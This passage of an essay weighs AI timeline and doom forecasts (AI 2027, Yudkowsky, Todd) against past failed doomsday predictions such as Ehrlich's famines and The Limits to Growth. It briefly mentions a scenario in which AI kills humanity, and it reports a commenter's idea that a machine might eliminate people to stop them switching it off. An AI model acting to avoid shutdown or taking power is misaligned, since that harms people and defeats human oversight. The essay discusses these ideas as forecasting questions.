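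Commenters objected to the date. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so judging everyone in 2028 would make no sense for about 80 percent of recorded forecasts. Another replied that the public mainly hears about the earliest dates, such as those in *AI 2027*, so people who had relied on the most publicized forecasts should reconsider if 2028 looked normal. The first commenter agreed that coverage favored very short timelines and expected this to cause trouble later. A third suggested that 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to judge, because the rapid growth in computing power for AI would probably have slowed by then.

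One commenter raised a different objection, which would apply to any predicted date. If 2028 passed without disaster, that would be evidence for longer timelines but would reveal little about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. Building it to find out, the commenter wrote, is "like pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded." The commenter did name some reassuring signs that could be observed before superintelligence exists. One was AI progress needing even more computing power than the current trend, since the first superintelligences would then depend on huge data centers and people would have more time to adapt. Another was algorithms improving more slowly despite the wide use of capable AI coding tools. Both signs, though, concern how fast AI improves more than what goals it would have.

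The author admitted paying too little attention to people's recorded forecasts, but said the replies about timelines didn't address the main question of whether distress was driving the focus on doom. That complaint was reasonable, but it is very hard to answer because a frightened person may still be right about the danger.

Events since mid-2025 have made the proposal's condition less likely to hold. AI agents have broken into real companies, and METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The objection that most forecasts lie well beyond 2028 has also weakened. Colbourn's bet runs to the end of 2027, and the one-year periods that Shlegeris and Christiano named will be over by November 2027. Suppose nothing has happened by then and nobody has slowed AI development much. A reader who had thought Shlegeris's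 20 percent and no risk at all were equally likely to be right would still have reason to see about a 44 percent chance that his figure was right.

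## What have AI forecasters done when their dates moved?

Some AI forecasts have already failed or moved, so we can already see how forecasters respond. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a technological catastrophe within about a decade. *AI 2027* pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. A critic who compares these forecasters with the Millerites has to find out whether they revised their forecasts or only reinterpreted them.

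### Five tests for revision

The forecaster's statements from before the date matter most. A forecaster who published a 30 percent chance for 2027 cannot later claim that 2027 was never a serious possibility, and critics cannot claim that the forecaster was sure of it.

The forecaster should also admit the error. William Miller did so in plain words, while Neal Chase claimed a perfect record.

An admission is worth more if it comes with a reason that other people can check. Nobody could check Hiram Edson's claim about the temple in heaven, but if a forecaster moves a date back because new AI models did worse than expected on a test, other people can look up the scores.

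If forecasters revise their dates honestly, the dates should move both earlier and later over several years. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to move the date later should move it later now, so honest revisions should be hard to predict. This test only works before the date arrives, because a date that has passed can only move later.

Forecasters should sometimes lower their p(doom), their estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They needn't do so every time a date slips, because when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will be catastrophic are separate questions. But if no evidence ever lowers any forecaster's p(doom), their beliefs probably don't rest on evidence.

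A forecaster can do well on all five tests and still be wrong about AI. The tests only help a reader decide how much weight to give that person's next predicted date.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Ben Garfinkel collected several of Yudkowsky's old predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had recently begun saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought newcomers were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. Garfinkel himself put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He called the examples cherry-picked, so they can show that Yudkowsky made bad predictions but not how often he made them.

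In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. He hoped superintelligence would come first, because he saw it as the way to survive. According to Garfinkel, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at first set out to build a superintelligence itself.

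In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." The institute was designing a new programming language, Flare, to build it. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived.

Both predictions had dates but no probabilities, though "my own guess" and "probably" express some doubt. Yudkowsky later admitted error by disavowing the work he did before 2003, writing that his plans had ignored how hard and how important it is to give an AI the right goals. Garfinkel recalled that this explanation was not about the dates, and as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly discussed why they were wrong. Garfinkel was relying on memory and a quick rereading. He could not tell when Yudkowsky stopped expecting a nanotechnology disaster, so it is unclear whether the passing of 2010 contributed to that change.

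Yudkowsky still changed his mind greatly. He had thought that building superintelligence quickly would save humanity, and he came to think that it would kill everyone. He gave up the plan he had founded his institute on, which is hard to describe as reinterpretation. But a critic can reply that he still expected extinction and changed only the expected cause, from nanotechnology to AI.

His confidence also grew. He recalls giving doom a probability of around 50 percent in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was close to certain. Over the same period, AI developed in a way he had not foreseen. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power. Companies have instead built powerful AI with enormous amounts of computing power and data. A mistake about how AI would be built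 would normally make a forecaster less sure of his other predictions, although AI can be dangerous however people build it. Hanson was also wrong to praise Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One commenter wrote that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that researchers with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Another defense was that the nanotechnology essay deserved no more attention than anyone's bad high school essay. Garfinkel later conceded that the post had not shown how to weigh the misses against Yudkowsky's early insight. But he rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organization and spend years working on it.

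Garfinkel has the stronger argument in that exchange. The early dates are a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they have little bearing on the much lower estimates of people such as Hubinger, who did not make those predictions.

### AI 2027's modal year and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, the blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. They wrote two endings, and in the worse one AI kills all humans by mid-2030, not in 2027.

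The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the one they thought most likely. The median year, by which a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of arrival, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent during 2027, 15 percent during 2028 and 10 percent during 2029, and spreads the other 50 percent thinly over later decades. The modal year is 2027, but the forecaster gives a 75 percent chance that the AI will not exist by the end of that year, and the median is the end of 2029.

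AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives two authors' medians at publication for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI): 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Alexander disclosed at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander's own median was later than Kokotajlo's, and he suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Without that post, the team's later statement that they had never been confident of 2027 would look like reinterpretation.

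AI 2027 kept the year in its title after its writers' median forecasts had moved later. One writer's median was already past 2027 before the scenario came out. The writers did not add a note to the foreword explaining the difference between their modal year and their medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The Watch Tower Society's cautions about 1975 did not stop its members from acting on the date, and forecasters who put a year in a title should expect readers to act on it despite any caveats.

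### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo began moving his median later in February 2025, before publication. He credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague had been developing, but added that he was probably convinced because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, had shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and no longer remembers exactly why, but attributes the change partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. This is a weak point in the record, because being around such people is not evidence about AI, although they may have good arguments.

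In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a large jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited an earlier argument for very fast progress that year. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it too often. If the argument had been right, AI might have been completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August, but it was not. The length of task AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. Progress had sped up, but by much less than Greenblatt had thought possible.

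Kokotajlo discussed this with Greenblatt, largely agreed, and moved his median to the end of 2029. By November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland moved to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its model, and to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model. In a post on X, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when the scenario was published and were now a bit longer still.

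In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI forecasts, treated the post as a surrender. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it appeared, and he now wrote that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy on a fantasy. Vice President Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*, and Marcus reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. Marcus also complained that the hosts of podcasts popular in Washington had promoted the scenario and refused to let him answer it.

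Marcus fairly complains that influential people heard a vivid story with a year in its title and much less about how unsure its authors were. But "postponed" suggests that the authors had committed to a date, when they had given it less than even odds. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was barely true, since Kokotajlo's median was around 2030 and he thought the chances were close to even. In the same article, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but he gave no probability.

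Newspapers reported an even larger retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared 2027 with "the early 2030s", the team's new forecast for AI that can code autonomously. The article noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. It also said the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, although the headline reported a delay to such a date.

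AI Futures Project objected to similar articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other papers. The reporters had compared an old modal year with a new figure close to a median, and had mistaken a forecast based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, which made the mistake easy to make. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, the team wrote to each publication and got one reply, which denied any error.

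A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller but still real change. The team counts a bare year as the middle of that year. On that basis, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from mid-2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years in nine months. Lifland's moved by three and a half years in the same period. So for most of 2025, the forecast dates receded faster than time passed. It was reasonable for critics who had seen other predicted dates recede to notice this.

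### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Combining the categories, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

The misses went in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score had risen only from 72 to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters also found that a graph they had published with the scenario was wrong. AI was improving at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had drawn, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their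 model should have produced. They were honest to admit this, but readers in April 2025 saw only the faulty curve, so it is fair to judge the forecast by that curve.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, events take about one and a half times as long. The scenario covers the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027, then a year in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. Dividing both periods by 0.65 moves that rapid change to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it somewhat further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

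Forecasters who grade themselves can look more accurate by choosing what to count. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the team itself estimated that this speedup was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The critic granted that revenue was doing better, at 80 percent, and the *AI 2027* side replied that it had since passed the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the shortfall in the speedup mainly to having overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

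The estimated pace then rose as more data came in. A July 2026 note put it at about 75 percent, and in August the team gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

### Earlier dates in 2026

AI Futures Project had promised to move its dates in either direction, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

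Outsiders could check most of the reasons. METR had improved its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept to the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

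That last change is more a matter of judgment. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling, the change accounts for roughly six months of the difference. The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who were "doubling down" on very early dates. This is weak evidence, because committed believers may double down whether or not they are right, and employees of AI companies also have money at stake.

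*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave ranges as well as medians for the arrival of the Automated Coder, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance by January 2027, 50 percent by November 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030. Events could show Kokotajlo to be wrong fairly soon. Lifland's range is so wide that almost no single outcome could show it to be wrong, which is reasonable for someone so uncertain but makes the forecast hard to score.

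The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had attributed roughly 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, the scenario's prediction for this kind of speedup had been the furthest behind schedule. The group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50 percent chance before 2029.

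Even Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. The team gave this number near the top of their post and clearly admitted that they had expected too little. In a section on why the model was wrong, they considered several explanations but wrote that they could not reach strong conclusions about any of them.

The new dates also depend heavily on one METR report about one company, Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at the low end much of the forecasters' surprise would probably disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that Anthropic redacted part of the report. The forecasters did make several simpler projections, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they published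 quickly and warned of possible mistakes.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were now overreacting. He thought many of them were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If so, the forecasters had been slow to react to public information and then changed their forecasts too much at once.

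The milestones differ, so the dates in the following table make sense only when compared with others for the same milestone.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
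| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

The November update gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to the authors' definition of AGI, would arrive before 2028. That is the best figure to compare with the 2025 AGI medians, and by that measure Kokotajlo's forecast has returned to about where it started.

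Changing the milestone can obscure how far a forecast has moved. The Automated Coder is a somewhat weaker milestone than the "superhuman coder" of the original forecast, so part of any apparent speedup between the two comes from the new definition. The forecasters publish their definitions, so a careful reader can allow for this, but few newspaper readers will. They also blurred the distinction they had asked journalists to respect by titling the November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "after all" make sense only if 2027 was the original forecast.

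Since the start of 2025 these dates have moved both ways, as one would hope. The longer history is less impressive. By the team's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted the next change, so both forecasters were probably too slow to accept how fast AI was improving. Critics who speak of failed prophecy have the opposite fault in mind, and the year in the title has not yet begun.

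### Most forecasters expected too little

Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

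The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had foreseen this kind of progress, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

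Todd had made the same mistake, giving only a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Todd also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. Todd attributed the errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and to misreading how scores rise, since going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20. Others can learn from this revision because Todd wrote down the numbers in advance and gave a cause for each error.

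Todd places *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The comparison calls for some caution because Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and so had an interest in the result. The errors were also related, since anyone who doubted that the fast trend would continue was bound to be too low on several questions at once, so a dozen such misses should not be counted as a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

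Todd's results support people who gave short timelines. They don't support AI doom claims in the same way, because Todd scored forecasts of test results, company revenue and AI use at work, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction like that. Fast progress weakens one common reply to the warnings, that powerful AI is too far away to worry about. But investors who expect enormous profits and no disaster can also say that fast progress proved them right. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

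### Did p(doom) move when the dates did?

Later dates should usually lower p(doom) a little, because they leave more time for safety research and for laws. A commenter asked the *AI 2027* team about this on the LessWrong version of their January 2026 post. Someone, apparently one of the authors, replied that they tracked p(doom) much less closely than timelines. In the author's view, news about governments and companies had been mostly bad over the past few years, while technical news had been good on average. AGI would be built "in more haste, by less competent people" than the author had expected in 2022. But researchers had become better at seeing what happens inside AI systems, and had a decent chance of building an honest AI, about as capable as a person, that could help with the rest of the problem. The author usually said that the good and bad news roughly canceled out.

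That answer is coherent and includes a real concession about the technical danger. It is also very convenient, because if good and bad news always cancel out, no evidence ever changes the belief. The same team publishes its medians to the nearest month and explains changes in the doubling time of a benchmark, but it has no comparable record of how the number that worries the public most has changed.

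In December 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed and many timelines had grown longer, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed well-known AI safety figures for MIT Technology Review, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Kokotajlo. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Lovely introduced the interviews as an account of why they were "still worried". The setback concerned how soon powerful AI would arrive and gave them little reason to decide that it would be safe, so their continued worry is weak evidence that nothing would change their minds. Lovely also sought out people known for their concern. Anyone who had stopped worrying by then would have been less likely to appear, much as groups that dissolve after a failed prophecy are left out of books about such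 groups.

People have changed their minds about parts of the danger. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that many researchers had lost faith in arguments for a sudden leap to superintelligence, which had once been central to the case for doom, and gave less weight to the catastrophe predicted in those arguments. The individuals he names, though, became more worried. Yudkowsky went from about even odds of doom to near-certainty. Holden Karnofsky, who had publicly dismissed the risk, came to take it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong, which Garfinkel counts in his favor. Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland has explained a fall in p(doom) as carefully as they explain a change of date. They could answer the critics on this point fairly easily by publishing a p(doom) beside each new median date and stating in advance what evidence would lower it.

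## Do past failed doomsday predictions make AI doom less likely?

The track record argument is that people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and the world is still here. Someone who cannot judge whether an AI researcher's p(doom) is reasonable may still notice this. Of the four arguments in the comparison with prophecy, it bears most directly on whether AI doom claims are true. It depends on how often past predictions of doom came true and how closely they resemble today's warnings about AI, not on how believers behave when a predicted date passes.

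### A century of technological apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor made the best recent version of the argument in an April 2026 essay for Palladium. He excludes religious prophecies, because those believers expected God to bring about a perfect world, and considers only predictions that technology would destroy civilization. He finds hardly any before 1914. British intellectuals worried in the 1860s that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, the fear became widespread. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mostly through attacks from the air.

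Landau-Taylor estimates that the next war, World War II, killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century. People then began to fear nuclear weapons. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described cobalt bombs whose fallout would stay deadly for years. Many people came to believe that a war would poison the whole planet, but nobody built such bombs. In the 1980s people feared nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and billions would starve. Other writers expected overpopulation, exhausted resources or pollution to end civilization. Later fears were of global warming and, most recently, AI.

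In Palladium's explanation of the pattern, researchers first describe a danger that would end civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Somebody then writes a vivid account, on much weaker grounds, in which it happens within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, without anyone announcing that the catastrophe is no longer expected. As with an availability cascade, the fact that a danger is well known is therefore poor evidence that it is real.

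Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning. He also accepts that technology grows more destructive over time, and that we must therefore be closer to a technological apocalypse than people were in 1918. This second concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because surviving a century of weaker technology gives only limited reassurance that we will survive stronger technology.

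Some of the history in Palladium's essay is open to dispute. *Apocalypse, Constantly*, an essay by the critic Adam Kirsch reposted by Reader Supported News, links the fear that humanity would destroy itself to Hiroshima, but Baldwin's speech supports Palladium's earlier date. Palladium also states that 2024 was the first year the Doomsday Clock cited the risk of AI destroying humanity. Yet the head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which uses the clock to show how near it thinks disaster is, said of AI that year that "we’re not yet convinced that it’s existential", according to notes by the podcaster Liron Shapira.

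A bigger problem is that nuclear winter does not belong on a list of failed predictions, because it is a conditional claim and nobody has fought a nuclear war since researchers proposed it. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. But when Pengfei Yu and colleagues studied the wildfire smoke in *Science* in 2019, they also found that sunlight had heated the soot and lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometers, the effect that nuclear winter depends on. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce.

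### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Predictions of mass famine make a better test, because the best-known one had a date. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, wrote in a 1967 article that "vast famines" would come "between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve (Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) reprints the passage). *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 bestseller he wrote with his wife Anne, put the deaths in the 1970s. He wrote that they would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

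World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists the famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Its figures for the 1970s include 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh, 1.21 million in Cambodia, 230,000 in the Chinese province of Henan and 200,000 in Ethiopia. Adding East Timor and the Sahel brings the total to about 3.3 million. Counting all the deaths from the Biafra famine, which began in the 1960s, raises it to 5.1 million. The world's death rate fell, and even 5.1 million deaths is only about 2.5 percent of 200 million, the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean.

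These figures are rough and leave out smaller famines. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) warns that estimates for a single famine can differ by several million, but no reasonable correction would make the forecast correct. Ehrlich was also largely wrong about the cause. The Khmer Rouge starved Cambodia through deliberate policy. In Bangladesh, food per person did not fall significantly, but after severe floods people expected a shortage and bought in panic, which raised prices beyond what the poor could afford.

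In a 2011 interview that Reason's *Seven Billion People Today* quotes, Ehrlich defended his claim that the battle to feed humanity was over. He said that about 240 million people had died of starvation since the book, and asked "in what sense was it wrong". His figure covers four decades and presumably includes chronic hunger as well as famine, whereas the book had specified the 1970s and predicted a rising death rate. Ehrlich was reinterpreting his prediction, as Leland Jensen's sect did with theirs.

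The argument resumed when Ehrlich died in March 2026. World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* complained that some obituaries ignored the hundreds of millions of people affected by famine in recent decades, though far fewer died. In contrast, Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) objected that the *New York Times* had called his forecasts merely "premature". That objection is fair, since "premature" suggests the famines were still coming. Famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022, compared with some 130 million in the century before, according to World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. It also found a worrying recent rise, with as many deaths in the last five years as from 1990 to 2000.

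Ehrlich's forecast failed more clearly than most prophecies because he wrote that no crash program could help, which ruled out the excuse that his warning had averted the disaster. The forecast also did harm. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that the Ehrlichs' work helped spread contraception but also encouraged mass sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. So acting on a warning in case it is true isn't always the cautious choice.

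Human Progress (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". The comparison is loose, because Yudkowsky allowed a fair chance of survival and was far less certain than Ehrlich. The article makes a better point by repeating a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich: how many years must pass without the world ending before you accept that your reason for expecting the end was wrong? Ehrlich never gave a number and continued to believe that only his dates were wrong.

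### *The Limits to Growth*

Critics often mention Ehrlich's book together with *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972), but the two made very different predictions. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, commissioned the 1972 study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team built a computer model, World3, that linked population, food, natural resources, industry and pollution. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that the earth probably could not support current rates of growth "much beyond the year 2100, if that long".

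Many people remember the book as predicting that minerals would run out within a few decades. That memory comes from a calculation of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. Oilfield Wiki's *The Limits to Growth* reproduces the example of chromium. The world had 775 million tons and mined 1.85 million a year, enough for about 419 years at a constant rate. But consumption was growing by 2.6 percent a year, which shortens the time to

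ln(1 + 0.026 × 419) / 0.026 ≈ 95 years

or until about 2067. For oil, Meadows and colleagues got 20 years by the same method, or 50 if the true reserves were five times as large. Oil obviously did not run out in 1992. Anyone who read the shorter figure as a forecast was right to call it wrong, but the larger figure shows that the team expected new discoveries, and they meant the exercise to show how quickly growth eats into a fixed supply.

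The model's main scenario has not failed yet because its dates are only now arriving. In that scenario, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to an article on the website Resilience. In the 2010s, Graham Turner compared the model's scenarios with real data and found that the closest match was one that ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* repeated the comparison with newer data. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model to fit recent history and still found a collapse beginning in the coming decade.

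A good fit to the data so far supports a prediction of collapse less than it may seem to, because scenarios with and without a collapse can both show growth before the peak. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past world population that matched it well and reached infinity on 13 November 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisited that date a month before it came. Population growth began slowing soon after the 1960 prediction was published, and the day passed quietly. Anyone counting failed doomsday predictions has to decide whether to include this one, since no scientist can have literally expected an infinite number of people. *The Limits to Growth* can't be counted as either a failed or a successful prediction until the 2030s.

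### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely a new case is, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a critic lists 200 predictions that the world would end, all of them wrong. The next one could still come true, because a rare event can easily fail to happen 200 times in a row. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple rule for estimating that chance. It assumes at the start that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then updates on the record. If s out of n predictions came true, the chance that the next one will is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With no successes in 200, that is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent.

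A p(doom) of 0.5 percent is far below what most worried AI researchers give, but it isn't negligible, because a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone alive equals about 40 million expected deaths.

A critic can answer that Laplace's rule overestimates the chance that a prophet is right. The rule also implies an even chance that at least one of the next 200 predictions will come true, and nobody should believe that about the next 200 sects to name a date. The estimate is this high because the rule initially gives substantial weight to the possibility that prophets are usually right. Someone who starts out more skeptical will end up with an estimate well below 0.5 percent.

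The number of failures is also arbitrary, since the twenty dates that Jensen and his deputy set could count as twenty failures or one. With 20 failures in all, the rule gives the next prediction a 4.5 percent chance of coming true, and with 1,000 it gives 0.1 percent. Ehrlich's case is also hard to count, because according to Palladium he also helped organize the campaign to spread the theory of nuclear winter, and two predictions promoted by the same person are not independent tests.

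The figure depends even more on the kind of case counted. Religious prophecies have the worst record because they aren't based on evidence about the events they predict. Dorothy Martin's prediction of a flood, for example, came from messages that had no connection with the weather. Its failure shows that revelation is a bad way to forecast floods, but it has little bearing on a forecast that starts from measurements of what AI can do.

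Scientists' warnings have a mixed record. Ehrlich was wrong about mass famines, but others were right about damage to the ozone layer. If 5 out of a fair list of 20 such warnings had proved sound, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 6/22, or 27 percent, chance of being sound. I have seen no such list, and it would be hard to agree on one. Even with one, the figure would be the chance of some serious harm, not of extinction.

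People who fear AI often prefer a different reference class: cases where a more capable newcomer displaced an older species or technology. Our ancestors outlasted the Neanderthals, and cars replaced working horses. Displacement looks common in this class, but partly because people remember the newcomers that won. Most new species and inventions displace nothing. A commenter on the blog thezvi points out that humans have not driven most other species to extinction, because we want to keep some and don't care about the rest. The same commenter thinks a machine might have a stronger motive to eliminate us, such as stopping people from switching it off. AI also differs from these cases because people build it and choose how to train it, whereas horses had no part in designing cars.

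AI doom can also be compared with things other than failed prophecies. Eleanor Konik, writing on LessWrong, cites real collapses such as the fall of Rome and the end of the Maya cities, which many people survived. Even people who agree that nuclear weapons are the right comparison disagree about which nuclear danger AI resembles. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack.

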